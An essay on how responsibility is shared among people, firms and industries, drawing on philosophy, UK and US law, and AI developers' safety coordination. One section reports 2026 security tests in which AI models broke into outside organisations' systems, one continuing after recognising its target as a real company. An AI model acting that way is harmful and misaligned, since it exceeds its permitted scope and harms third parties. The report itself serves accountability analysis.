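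At firm A, two people each held half of the information, whereas at Grenfell several firms could have found out all they needed to know. The inquiry held each of those firms responsible for failing to do its own part. Relying on a specialist is reasonable only if you know what the specialist has agreed to check. The inquiry had no power to decide criminal or civil liability, and in 2024 prosecutors did not expect to decide on charges until the end of 2026.

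### The boss, the members, the role or the company

The simplest rule holds the person at the top responsible for everything. It gives a chief executive a strong reason to find out about dangers, and outsiders don't have to reconstruct who did what. Thompson objects that leaders may suffer for things they could not have prevented, or may "take responsibility" without suffering at all. When Boeing dismissed its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, in December 2019, he left with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits.

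If every member is held responsible instead, nobody can escape blame by pointing to a colleague. But the engineer who asked about the single sensor would then be as much to blame as someone who hid the change from the FAA. Thompson also warns that if everyone is responsible, no one is likely to do anything about the problem.

Thompson prefers to tie responsibility to people's roles. He argues that after a failure, an organisation should name particular people to monitor its work and fix faulty procedures or recommend changes to them. If they neglect that duty, it will be clear whom to blame for the next disaster. At firm A, one engineer would review every change to the tank. He admits that such overseers need to be independent and well informed, and that inside information often comes from friendship with the people they are supposed to watch. Roles can also leave gaps between them, as they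 did at Grenfell. Naming an overseer now also doesn't settle who was to blame for a leak last year.

The remaining option is to hold the organisation itself liable. English law used to make this very difficult. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The owner, P&O, could be convicted of manslaughter only if someone senior enough to count as its "directing mind" was personally guilty. The courts would not add together the faults of several people, and the prosecution collapsed in 1990.

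The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 removed that obstacle in the United Kingdom. An organisation commits the offence if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. Senior managers must have played a substantial part in the breach, but no individual manager has to be guilty of an offence. A court can impose an unlimited fine and order the organisation to correct what went wrong. The Act can apply to a case like firm A's if somebody dies and the failure to compare the two changes results from gross mismanagement by senior managers.

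One objection is that shareholders pay the fine, or taxpayers if the organisation is a council, while the managers responsible may pay nothing. Prosecutors also cannot charge an individual under the Act with helping to commit the offence, although they can still charge someone with manslaughter for his own gross negligence. Another objection is that the requirement about senior managers is easier to meet in a small firm, where the owner runs everything. The first company convicted under the Act, Cotswold Geotechnical in 2011, had eight employees and was fined £385,000.

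The objections to punishing organisations are much weaker when the purpose is compensation. Thompson (2004) points out in *The Problem of Many Hands* that we can fine a company or make it pay compensation without first deciding whether it is a moral agent. Thompson also separates degrees of fault from shares of compensation, so firm A can compensate the town even if the chief engineer bears most of the blame.

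### AI models in other companies' systems

In July 2026 the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the computer systems of three outside organisations during security tests. It found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, and two of the organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026). Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Irregular, a startup that several leading developers use to test their models, had provided the test environments, which were connected to the internet when they should not have been.

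Models from Meta and OpenAI also compromised outside organisations while Irregular was testing them. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that all three developers pointed to a "misconfiguration" involving Irregular. The same month, OpenAI disclosed a separate breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a sealed test.

The developers described the fault differently. Meta attributed its case to a configuration error by the testing firm, Irregular, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* reports that OpenAI also described the misconfiguration as Irregular's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the fault to a misunderstanding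 between the two companies. It says neither knew about the open connection, and both could have reviewed their records more thoroughly.

Irregular stressed that none of its cases involved an escape from a sealed environment and that no issues remained open. It later published what it called key findings, but The Record reports that they added nothing to earlier disclosures and did not give the total number of incidents.

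Anthropic had also chosen to test the models without the safeguards it builds into its public versions. It told the models they had no internet access and set no limits on where they could search. For third-party tests, it generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards.

If a check by either company would have revealed the connection, each company's failure to check was a but-for cause of the breaches. Ignorance is a weak excuse for both, because blocking access to real systems was a basic condition of safe testing, and either company could have confirmed beforehand that access was blocked. Unlike Rosa and Sam, who had no reason to suspect a problem, the companies were deliberately testing how well a model could attack computers.

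Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of model behaviour, because the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. In a later assessment, it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. It concluded that they had tended to discount evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. One model had identified its target as a real company and continued, assuming the company was part of the exercise.

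This revision moves some responsibility from Irregular to Anthropic, which trained the models. It doesn't clear Irregular, because the breaches still required the open connection. It also doesn't make the models a third party that can take the blame instead of either company. That would be a version of blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum identifies as a barrier to accountability.

In July, Anthropic also wrote that it was approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", following a practice of reviewing accidents without blame. That practice can encourage people to admit mistakes. But Thompson criticises the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 for refusing to judge any individual, because future officials then learn less about what they should do differently. Anthropic's account has a similar weakness, because it does not identify whose job it was to confirm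 that the environments were closed.

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has since asked outside testers to verify that their environments are isolated before every test. This at least makes the testers responsible for the check. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigate the four incidents and interview its employees. Until the findings of such an investigation are published, most of the evidence about who was at fault comes from companies with a stake in the answer.

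## How far do suppliers, investors and employees share responsibility?

A company that builds a dangerous AI model needs chips, money and staff, but the people who provide them usually don't decide whether to release it. Their help leads to harm only if somebody else makes a bad choice. By contrast, if ten people push a car off a cliff, each of them takes part directly in the wrong.

Tests of causation don't capture this difference. In the reservoir case, the Shapley value assigned A's indispensable electricity supplier as much responsibility as A, although only A spilled poison. Philosophers and lawyers instead use the idea of complicity, which means responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong that someone else carries out. They disagree about whether the helper must also intend to take part.

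Suppose a developer's tests show that its new model could help terrorists make a biological weapon. The chief executive releases it anyway to beat a rival, and terrorists use it to kill thousands of people. A chip company had sold the developer processors on its usual terms, despite knowing that the developer had a reputation for recklessness. Priya owns a tiny part of the developer through her pension fund. Mei, a safety engineer, argued against the release but then helped prepare the model for it.

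### Meaning to take part

The American legal philosopher Christopher Kutz wrote *Complicity* (2000) about people who can truthfully say they made no difference. The blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* explains that we ordinarily assume people are accountable for a harm only if they made a difference to it and could have controlled whether it happened. Members of a large group may meet neither condition. Kutz's best-known example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. Thousands of airmen took part, and the city was already burning before many of them dropped their bombs.

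Kutz bases accountability on intention instead. He holds that a person who intends to do her part in a group's action is accountable for that action, however little difference her own part made.

Mei is accountable for the release because she meant to do her part in preparing it, even though she argued against it and another engineer could have replaced her. The chip company isn't accountable, because it meant only to sell processors. It would be if it had worked with the developer to design a computing system for this particular model and its launch. Priya may not even know she owns the shares, so she hardly means to take part in anything. An early investor who put in money to help the developer win the race would be more like Mei.

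This account works well for the airmen, but it assigns too little responsibility to a supplier that knows exactly what it is helping with and cares only about the sale. In *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, Lawson (2013) finds Kutz's principle an attractive starting point but argues that it needs expanding.

### Degrees of complicity

Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, draw partly on experience of emergency medical work in war zones, where aid workers may have to deal with armed groups. They think a helper can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, as long as she contributes knowingly. How much blame she deserves depends on how bad the wrong was, how responsible she was for her contribution, how much it contributed, and how far she shared the wrongdoer's purpose. The online note *What is complicity?* gives their formula as:

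blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A contributor bears more responsibility the closer her contribution is to the harm, so someone who fires a rifle bears more than someone who obtained it. Her responsibility also depends on whether she could reverse her contribution, and on whether she made the plan, eagerly adopted it or merely complied.

The scores below are invented and range from 0 to 1. Badness is 1 for everyone because the wrong is the same, and nobody in the example shares the chief executive's purpose.

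| | Responsibility | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame | Accountable on Kutz's account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip company | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 | No |
| Priya | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.001 | No |
| Mei | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.27 | Yes |

The chip company is about as blameworthy as Mei under Lepora and Goodin's formula, whereas only Mei is accountable under Kutz's account. If Mei had been fairly keen on the release, scoring 0.5 for shared purpose, her blame under the formula would rise to 0.72. The two accounts also give different results for an airman at Dresden who reluctantly dropped his bombs into an already raging fire. The formula assigns him almost no blame because his contribution and shared purpose are both close to zero, but Kutz holds him accountable for the raid.

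The formula is a useful list of what to consider, but nobody should take its numbers too seriously. How bad the wrong was counts only in the first half of the formula, so eagerly helping with a petty theft could score almost as high as eagerly helping with a massacre, unless the score for shared purpose already reflects how bad the purpose was.

### When does the law treat a supplier as an accomplice?

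American courts require much more than knowledge. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court considered whether Facebook, Twitter and Google had aided and abetted an attack in which an ISIS gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. The family of one victim had sued, alleging that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, recommended its posts through their algorithms, and did too little to remove them.

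The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It accepted that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities, but held that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong itself. The family did not allege that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack or that the companies had treated ISIS differently from billions of other users.

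But a helper doesn't have to be at the scene. The Court relied on *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which an appeal court held a burglar's partner liable for a murder he committed during a break-in. She had kept the accounts and handled the paperwork for his trade in stolen goods for years. Her help was regular and deliberate enough to make her liable, even though she had not planned the killing.

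The Supreme Court took the same approach in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico sued seven American gun makers over weapons that had reached its drug cartels. A federal statute bars most suits against gun makers for crimes that others commit with the guns, so Mexico argued that the makers had themselves broken the law by aiding dealers who sold illegally to traffickers. The Court had little doubt that such sales took place and that the makers knew it, but it ruled unanimously against Mexico. The makers sold to independent distributors, who supplied the dealers, and Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the makers knew which dealers were breaking the law.

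Selling to the general public seldom counts as assisting a crime, because a seller who offers everyone the same terms has not joined in any particular customer's crime. Failing to stop a customer usually isn't assistance either, unless the seller has a separate duty to act. If knowing that some customers would misuse a product were enough to make a seller liable, a phone company could be liable for every crime planned by phone.

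The Court contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction it had upheld in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943). A typical doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year, but the pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, even after the authorities warned it that doctors were buying from it to supply an illegal trade.

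The chip company in the example is much more like the gun makers. It would be closer to the pharmacy if it had offered the developer a discount on a bigger order after officials warned it that the developer was selling weapon designs. It could also be separately liable for its own carelessness, and the statute that protects gun makers does not cover chips.

*Amicus Brief of Dean Erwin Chemerinsky and Professor Christopher Kutz* (2025) supported Mexico in the gun case, arguing that "business as usual" is no defence. It cited a case in which a court allowed a claim to proceed against a bookseller that sold a model's photograph, allegedly knowing that the buyer would alter it to defame her. In another case, a pupil handed erasers back to classmates who were throwing them, and a girl lost an eye when one hit her. The court held that the pupil had aided the throwing. These cases show that an ordinary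 sale, or help that involves no sale, can make someone an accomplice. But both helpers dealt directly with people whose plans or behaviour they knew, or allegedly knew, about, so the cases are weaker support for holding a manufacturer liable for the acts of dealers it can't identify.

### Two rulings from 2026

The Supreme Court has since narrowed secondary liability (liability for helping with someone else's wrong) in two other areas. Record companies had won a $1 billion verdict against the internet provider Cox because its customers were illegally sharing music. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers' Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports that Cox received at least 163,148 notices of infringement in two years and cut off only 32 customers for it. In March 2026 the Court reversed the verdict. According to Jones Day's *ISPs Off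 the Hook* (2026), it held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, which a plaintiff can prove by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it.

Lower courts had allowed liability for knowingly making a material contribution, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* explains. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority's rule might be too narrow. The ruling concerns copyright, so it doesn't settle what an AI supplier would owe for deaths, but McCarter & English's *Music Industry Is Singing the Blues After Court Rules for Cox* (2026) suggests that the Court's reasoning may extend to other general-purpose services.

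In *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), members of the Falun Gong religious movement alleged that Cisco had developed surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and persecute them. That is a more serious accusation than selling the same product to everyone. In June the Court ruled for Cisco because the two statutes the plaintiffs relied on, one on violations of international law and the other on torture, do not allow suits for aiding and abetting. It had declined to consider whether a helper must share the abuser's purpose or need only know about it. The decision makes it much harder for victims of abuses abroad to sue American suppliers, but it is no reason to think that a supplier in Cisco's position would be blameless.

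### An investor's share

Shareholders have even less to fear from the law, since they normally can't lose more than they invested, and a model AI liability bill would exempt passive investors as well as suppliers. The one widely used formula for an investor's share in what a company does comes from carbon accounting. The Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF), a group of banks and investors, calculates "financed emissions" from a listed company as:

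(amount invested or lent ÷ enterprise value including cash) × the company's emissions

Enterprise value including cash is roughly the market value of a company's shares plus its debts, without subtracting its cash. Suppose an oil company has shares worth $40 billion and debts of $10 billion, for a total of $50 billion. A fund that holds $500 million of the shares has financed 1% of the company. If the company's emissions are 20 million tonnes, including those from the fuel it sells, the fund's share is 200,000 tonnes.

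The shares of all the company's investors and lenders add up to its 20 million tonnes of emissions. Double counting occurs when the same emissions are attributed to two companies. If an airline burned the fuel that produced 3 million of those tonnes, the 3 million count towards the airline's emissions too. A fund that financed 1% of each company would count 30,000 tonnes twice. PCAF asks investors to report emissions from a company's suppliers and customers separately, which makes the overlap easier to see but doesn't remove it.

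The overlap matters little to an investor who only wants to know how heavily it depends on fossil fuels. But a court that used the figures to divide a bill would charge twice for the same tonne of emissions, as in the example of Chevron and the driver's country.

The formula is also a poor measure of complicity. It gives the same share to an investor who campaigns for lower emissions as to one who votes against every change, and it treats buying shares from another investor the same as giving the company new money. A lender's share can fall without any change in its loan or the company's emissions. If the oil company's shares rose in value to $90 billion, a bank that had lent it $500 million would be assigned 0.5% of its emissions instead of 1%.

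The danger from AI isn't measured in tonnes, so the formula could at most divide a cost that someone had already assigned to the developer. Priya's share would be tiny. A large investor that sits on the board and presses for an earlier release may deserve far more blame than its percentage share.

### Should the engineer stay?

Mei can stay and try to make the next release safer, or resign. The best argument for staying is that someone less careful may replace her. Suppose her testing would reduce the chance of a catastrophe next year from 2% to 1.8%. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, staying would save 2,000 lives on average, which is a strong reason to stay even if doing so makes her complicit.

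Lepora and Goodin think complicity is always wrong in itself but may still be the right choice if it is the only way to achieve a greater good. Mei doesn't meet this demanding condition if she could do equally useful work for a regulator or a university.

Mei may also be wrong about her effect. If her skill lets the developer release stronger models sooner, she might reduce one danger by 0.2 percentage points and add 0.3 to another. Her presence may reassure customers and regulators that somebody is in control. Her salary, and perhaps her shares, also give her a reason to believe that she does more good by staying. These doubts don't prove that she should leave, but she should be able to name something that went differently because she was there.

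Another argument for resigning applies whatever effect Mei has. *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* proposes, as an alternative to Kutz's account, that people can become complicit because their professional role depends on the principles of the organisation they work for. If the developer treats safety testing as a formality before a release it has already decided on, Mei can't do her job properly however carefully she runs the tests.

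Some AI staff gave similar reasons when they resigned in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over its plans to put advertising in ChatGPT. She wrote in the *New York Times* that she had once believed she could help the people building AI get ahead of the problems it would create, but OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer.

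Statements by employees who resign publicly are good evidence of what troubled them, but they can't show whether leaving did more good than staying. The statements are also poor evidence of what most staff think, because people who resign publicly attract more attention than those who quietly stay.

Resigning ends Mei's part in later releases, but it doesn't undo her work on this one. If she leaves without telling anyone what the tests found, the public may be no safer. She could instead refuse to work on a particular release, put her objections in writing or report the danger to the authorities. California's 2025 law on frontier AI bars retaliation against staff who assess catastrophic risks and report a specific and substantial danger, which makes silence harder to excuse.

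Mei could also act with her colleagues. That same February, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to refuse to let the American military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Joint letters such as this one and "Pacing the Frontier" let employees object without giving up their influence inside a company. If the developer can replace one safety engineer but not forty, Mei's threat to resign may achieve nothing alone but may stop a release if the other thirty-nine join her. She may therefore have a duty to find out whether they would join her before she decides that she can't make a difference.

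## Can a whole industry be responsible, and who must repair the harm?

Mei and her thirty-nine colleagues work for one company, so they can meet, share what they know and threaten to resign together. Rival AI developers have no common employer and no shared way of making decisions, so someone who blames "the AI industry" for racing ahead may be blaming nobody in particular. A, B and C share a reservoir but have never held a meeting, so they are in the same position.

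If an industry can't be responsible as a whole, each firm is responsible only for what it did itself. When the disaster would have happened even if any one firm had not contributed, each can also argue that it made no difference. Someone must still repair the harm, whoever is to blame.

### What makes a group an agent

The philosopher Peter French argued in "The Corporation as a Moral Person" (1979) that a company can be responsible in its own right because it has an internal decision structure. The structure consists of a chart showing who decides what, and rules for recognising a decision as the company's own. If the directors vote under those rules to close a factory, the company has decided to close it. A crowd has no such rules, so blaming a crowd can only mean blaming the people in it.

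In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit explain how a group can reach a view that most of its members reject. Suppose firm A will shut a valve if the valve is worn and a worn valve would leak. Its three directors disagree:

| | Is the valve worn? | Would a worn valve leak? | Shut the valve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Director 3 | No | Yes | No |
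| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most directors accept each of the two reasons for shutting the valve, but most also think it should stay open. The firm can't consistently hold all three majority views, so it needs a rule about which votes to follow. If the directors vote on the reasons and the firm acts on the result, it shuts the valve even though two of the three directors think it should stay open. List and Pettit hold such a group responsible if it faces a choice between right and wrong, can judge the options and controls which one it takes.

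States can also meet this kind of test. Collins, in *Distributing States' Duties*, points to their clear membership rules and to decision-making procedures that differ from those of their members. An industry usually has neither. No body could have considered the evidence about the town's water and decided for A, B and C together, so on these accounts only the three separate firms could be wrongdoers.

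### Strangers who should have organised themselves

Virginia Held challenged this conclusion in "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?" (1970). In one of her examples, a man attacks another passenger on an underground train, and the others do nothing, though together they could safely overpower him. She thought we could hold these strangers responsible as a collection, because any reasonable person would have seen what they needed to do.

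In another example, a building collapses on a man, and three passers-by must work together to free him. They can't agree how, and he dies. The right action isn't obvious here, so Held doesn't blame the three for failing to take it, but she thinks we may blame them for failing to form a group that could decide.

Schmid, in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, also thinks that strangers can deserve blame together without any organisation, but only if they have the right sort of practical knowledge of what they should be doing jointly. The train passengers plausibly have this knowledge. The passers-by know that they should free the man but have no shared idea of how.

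Sceptics reply that a collection of people with no way of deciding can't have a duty to decide. In "Collectives' Duties and Collectivization Duties" (2013), Stephanie Collins assigns the duties to individuals instead. Each passer-by must take steps towards forming a group that can act, and must respond to the steps the others take. In "What 'We'?" (2015), Holly Lawford-Smith also denies that an unorganised group can have obligations of its own.

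Held's and Collins's views differ on the variant of the reservoir case where no firm can save the town alone but any two can save it by releasing nothing. Suppose A discovers the danger and offers to stop if either of the others will. B and C don't reply, and all three release their poison. On Held's view, the three firms failed as a collection. On Collins's view, B and C failed in their duty to respond, while A did its part by trying to organise them, though it may still have been wrong to release its own poison.

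Collins's account is better for assigning blame because it separates A from the other firms. It also keeps most of what is attractive in Held's view, since no firm can excuse itself by saying there was no organisation to join. But a duty to take steps can be met with little effort, and A would deserve little credit if it had sent one vague email and ignored the answers.

### The blasting-cap makers

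Courts have faced a similar question about a real industry. In the 1950s, American children kept finding blasting caps, the small charges that set off dynamite, and getting hurt when they exploded. The caps carried no warning, and an explosion often destroyed the markings that identified the maker. Thirteen children hurt in twelve accidents across ten states sued six manufacturers and their trade association, the Institute of Makers of Explosives.

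The plaintiffs alleged that the manufacturers had made a joint decision about safety. Through their trade association, the companies collected reports showing between 86 and 137 accidents involving the caps each year from 1955 to 1959. The companies had considered and rejected putting warnings on the caps, and had lobbied against laws that would have required them. They replied that they had taken all reasonable steps, and that belonging to a trade association didn't give them joint control of the danger.

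In *Hall v. EI Du Pont De Nemours & Co., Inc* (1972), the federal judge Jack Weinstein refused to dismiss the children's claims. He described three ways to prove joint control of a risk:

- The companies explicitly agreed on their safety practices.
- They behaved so similarly that a court could infer a tacit agreement.
- They independently followed the same industry standard. This wouldn't always be enough, but it could be when nobody could identify the maker.

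Weinstein relied partly on a nineteenth-century case about two men who raced their horses along a crowded street. Only one of them hit anybody, but the court held both liable because the race itself had created the danger. The horsemen had chosen to race each other, whereas an AI company may speed up only because it fears that its rivals will. An agreement between AI developers would therefore be harder to prove, even though their race could be just as dangerous without one.

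Weinstein also suggested that a court could hold the industry liable as a single enterprise if the children proved that its members jointly knew of the risk and could jointly reduce it. He thought this might be fair for an industry of five or ten producers but "manifestly unreasonable" for one with thousands. The children would also have to show that each maker had been careless and that the caps probably came from one of the companies in court and not, for example, from a Canadian firm. The burden of proof would then shift to the manufacturers, as it had to the hunters in *Summers*.

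The same ruling covered three families who did know which company had made the cap but wanted to sue both Du Pont and Hercules. Weinstein dismissed each family's claim against the company that hadn't made the cap. He saw no reason to extend an unusual doctrine to families who could rely on ordinary law.

Weinstein was deciding only whether the children's case could continue, so his ruling did not establish that the industry had done wrong. His idea has had limited influence. Justice Mosk declined to apply it in *Sindell*, partly because DES had so many makers and they hadn't given a trade association control of safety.

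Trade associations have often escaped liability. *Trade Association Tort Liability* describes two New York decisions from the 1980s that cleared the associations that set safety standards for swimming pools and for tyres and wheel rims, because neither could force manufacturers to comply. Alabama's supreme court later departed from this approach. The New York rule reasonably ties liability to control, but it gives an industry a reason to keep its association too weak to enforce standards.

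Weinstein's test is much easier to pass than List and Pettit's. Six companies can know about a danger and be able to reduce it together without forming a single agent that makes decisions. The easier test is acceptable as a rule for compensating injured children when the explosion has destroyed the evidence, but it would be a poor basis for declaring every manufacturer equally to blame, including one that had argued for warnings and lost.

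### Responsibility for changing a system

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young was interested in harms for which finding culprits isn't enough. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) uses the example of clothing factories where people work 10 to 16 hours a day in busy seasons, often behind blocked fire exits and for less than the legal minimum wage. J.C. Penney, an American retailer with more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries, bought clothes through an importer that dealt with a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, which used many smaller factories and people sewing at home.

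A factory owner in this system can say that he is barely solvent and would lose orders to a competitor if he raised wages, and the retailer can say that it doesn't run the factory. Young doesn't accept either as a complete excuse, and she wants the law to punish owners who break it. But she thinks punishing them won't end the harm, because for each factory that closes, two more are likely to open elsewhere.

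She therefore adds what she calls the social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust system shares a responsibility to change it, even if nobody can trace a particular injury to them. This responsibility concerns the future more than the past, and people who bear it are not to blame for having taken part. Meeting it requires people to act together, so a shopper who stops buying the shirts but does nothing with others has met only a small part of it.

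In her later work, Young gave four guides to how much each participant should do:

- *Power*: how much the participant can influence the system.
- *Privilege*: how much it gains from the system, which usually also means it can better afford change.
- *Interest*: how much it stands to gain from reform. The victims often have the strongest interest, so they share the responsibility too.
- *Collective ability*: whether it can use an existing organisation, such as a union or a university, to get people to act together.

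Gunnemyr (2020) points out in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails* that taking part in the system makes someone responsible, and that these guides then help determine what that person should do.

### Miller's six links

The British political philosopher David Miller shares Thompson's worry that when everyone is responsible, nobody acts. In *Global Justice and Climate Change* (Miller, 2008), he therefore looks for principles that specify what each party must do, instead of leaving the duty to humanity as a whole.

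His connection theory looks for links between a party and the people who need help. Dzah, whose thesis criticises the theory, lists six and describes Miller as weighing them equally:

- *Causal responsibility*: the party helped to cause the harm.
- *Moral responsibility*: it deserves blame for the harm.
- *Outcome responsibility*: the harm resulted from its own action in a way that makes it fair for it to bear the cost, even without fault. A careful driver who hits a pedestrian is an example.
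- *Benefit*: it gained from what caused the harm.
- *Capacity*: it is able to help.
- *Community*: it belongs with the victims to a family, a nation or some other group whose members owe one another special help.

Suppose factories throughout a region are unsafe because retailers demand low prices and each factory fears losing orders. One former owner ran the most dangerous factory for twenty years, then sold it and retired rich. A foreign foundation could easily pay for repairs but has no connection with the clothing trade. The two theories give these answers:

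| | Young | Miller |
|---|---|---|
| Retailer | A large responsibility, because of its power and profits | A large duty, through benefit, capacity and its part in causing the harm |
| Current factory owner | Some responsibility, but little power | A duty through cause and outcome, limited by what he can afford |
| Retired owner | None as a participant, though he may be liable for past wrongs | A strong duty, through cause, blame, benefit and capacity |
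| Workers | A share, because of their interest in reform | They are the people to whom others owe help |
| National government | A large responsibility, because it sets and enforces the rules | A large duty, through community and capacity |
| Foreign foundation | None, because it doesn't take part | Some duty, through capacity alone |

The foundation is the clearest problem for Young. If the factories might collapse tomorrow and nobody else can pay, it seems wrong to say that the foundation has no duty because it never bought a shirt. Gunnemyr argues that participation is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of responsibility, and in the foundation's case it does look unnecessary. Young could answer that the foundation has an ordinary duty to help people in danger rather than a duty of justice, though this distinction would probably matter little to the workers.

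Young's approach seems better for the workers. They know which exits are locked, and Young cites research suggesting that safety monitoring often fails when employers leave workers out of it. Giving them a share of the responsibility doesn't mean blaming them, but it becomes unfair if anyone uses it to reduce what the retailer should do, especially where workers who organise risk dismissal or violence.

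Guljar (2026), in *Reimagining Justice Beyond Blame*, repeats Young's objection that Miller depends on tracing each individual's contribution to a harm, which is impossible when millions of people contribute. This is a good objection to assigning causal or outcome responsibility to shoppers. It is much weaker against Miller's theory as a whole, because nobody needs to trace a causal chain to know that the retailer profits or that the government can inspect buildings.

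Writing about states in *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks raises a different objection, that Miller's theory can leave those who caused suffering, and deserve blame for it, with no duty to remedy it. In the example, the retailer and the government might be so much better placed to repair the factories that the retired owner pays nothing.

One answer is to separate the duty to act now from the duty to bear the final cost. The retailer could pay for new exits immediately and then recover part of the money from the retired owner, much as a firm under joint and several liability can claim contribution. But someone would need the power to make the owner pay, and Brooks complains that no international mechanism can hold responsible states to account.

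Neither theory produces percentages, but Miller's lets us compare two parties link by link, so it is more useful for dividing a repair bill. Young's is more useful when no amount of money would be enough without changes to how the trade works.

### Does Young let wrongdoers off?

The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote the foreword to Young's *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011, five years after Young's death. There she objected to separating responsibility for the future so sharply from blame for the past. Suppose activists tell the retailer about the unsafe factories in 2005 and it does nothing. On Young's approach, they can tell it again in 2015 that it has a responsibility to act. But if they can never blame it for the ten years of inaction, it can ignore them indefinitely.

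Young's account partly answers this objection because it keeps ordinary liability. The retired owner can still go to prison if he broke the law, and activists can criticise the retailer for doing too little. Young avoided blaming people merely for taking part, partly because people who feel accused tend to defend themselves or blame someone else. That is a sensible reason to avoid blame when recruiting allies, but it doesn't show that the retailer is blameless.

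Guljar proposes "transformative sanctions", which authorities would justify by how the sanctions could change a system rather than by what anyone deserves. For example, a government might ban the retailer's imports until its suppliers had safe exits. This would put real pressure on the retailer, but it doesn't fully answer Nussbaum's point that the retailer has done wrong by waiting.

The best response is to accept her point. Buying from a factory in an unjust system may not be blameworthy in itself, but knowingly ignoring a duty to help change that system can be. Young's theory still works with this amendment because it explains where the duty came from.

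### How organised are AI developers?

AI developers are now more organized than strangers on a train. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This resembles the blasting-cap makers' collection of accident reports. It is good evidence of joint awareness, but it doesn't give the Forum the power to stop a member from releasing a model.

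The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter in July 2026 could express a common view but, unlike chief executives, couldn't commit their companies to anything. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Altman promised to match that commitment, while xAI's Musk wrote "Dario is right".

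Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI had each promised something they could do alone. To coordinate the pace, however, the companies would need a procedure for deciding how fast to go and what to do about a member that went faster. Such a procedure would bring them much closer to being an agent in List and Pettit's sense.

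On 29 September, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary White House accord with President Donald Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). These measures could make each company more careful, but they don't give the six a way to make decisions together. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force".

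Miller thinks voluntary cooperation between states can work without a world government. But he assumes the states have agreed on fair targets, and that some authority monitors the states and identifies those that fall short. The accord starts to provide this monitoring, but it doesn't set a shared target.

The developers therefore still look like separate agents, though they have far less excuse than Held's passers-by. They are few, they have lawyers and places to meet, and several of their leaders have publicly agreed about the danger. Under Collins's account, each should make specific offers to the others and answer those it receives. Zuckerberg may be right that a common slowdown is unnecessary, but Meta should then explain what would change its position.

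Competition law is a more legitimate reason for caution. The families in the blasting-cap litigation first argued that the manufacturers had illegally conspired to stop competing on safety, and that claim failed only because of a missed deadline. An agreement to slow down AI would be meant to increase safety, but it could still attract a lawsuit. A company worried about this can ask the government for permission to coordinate, and asking would itself be a step towards organising.

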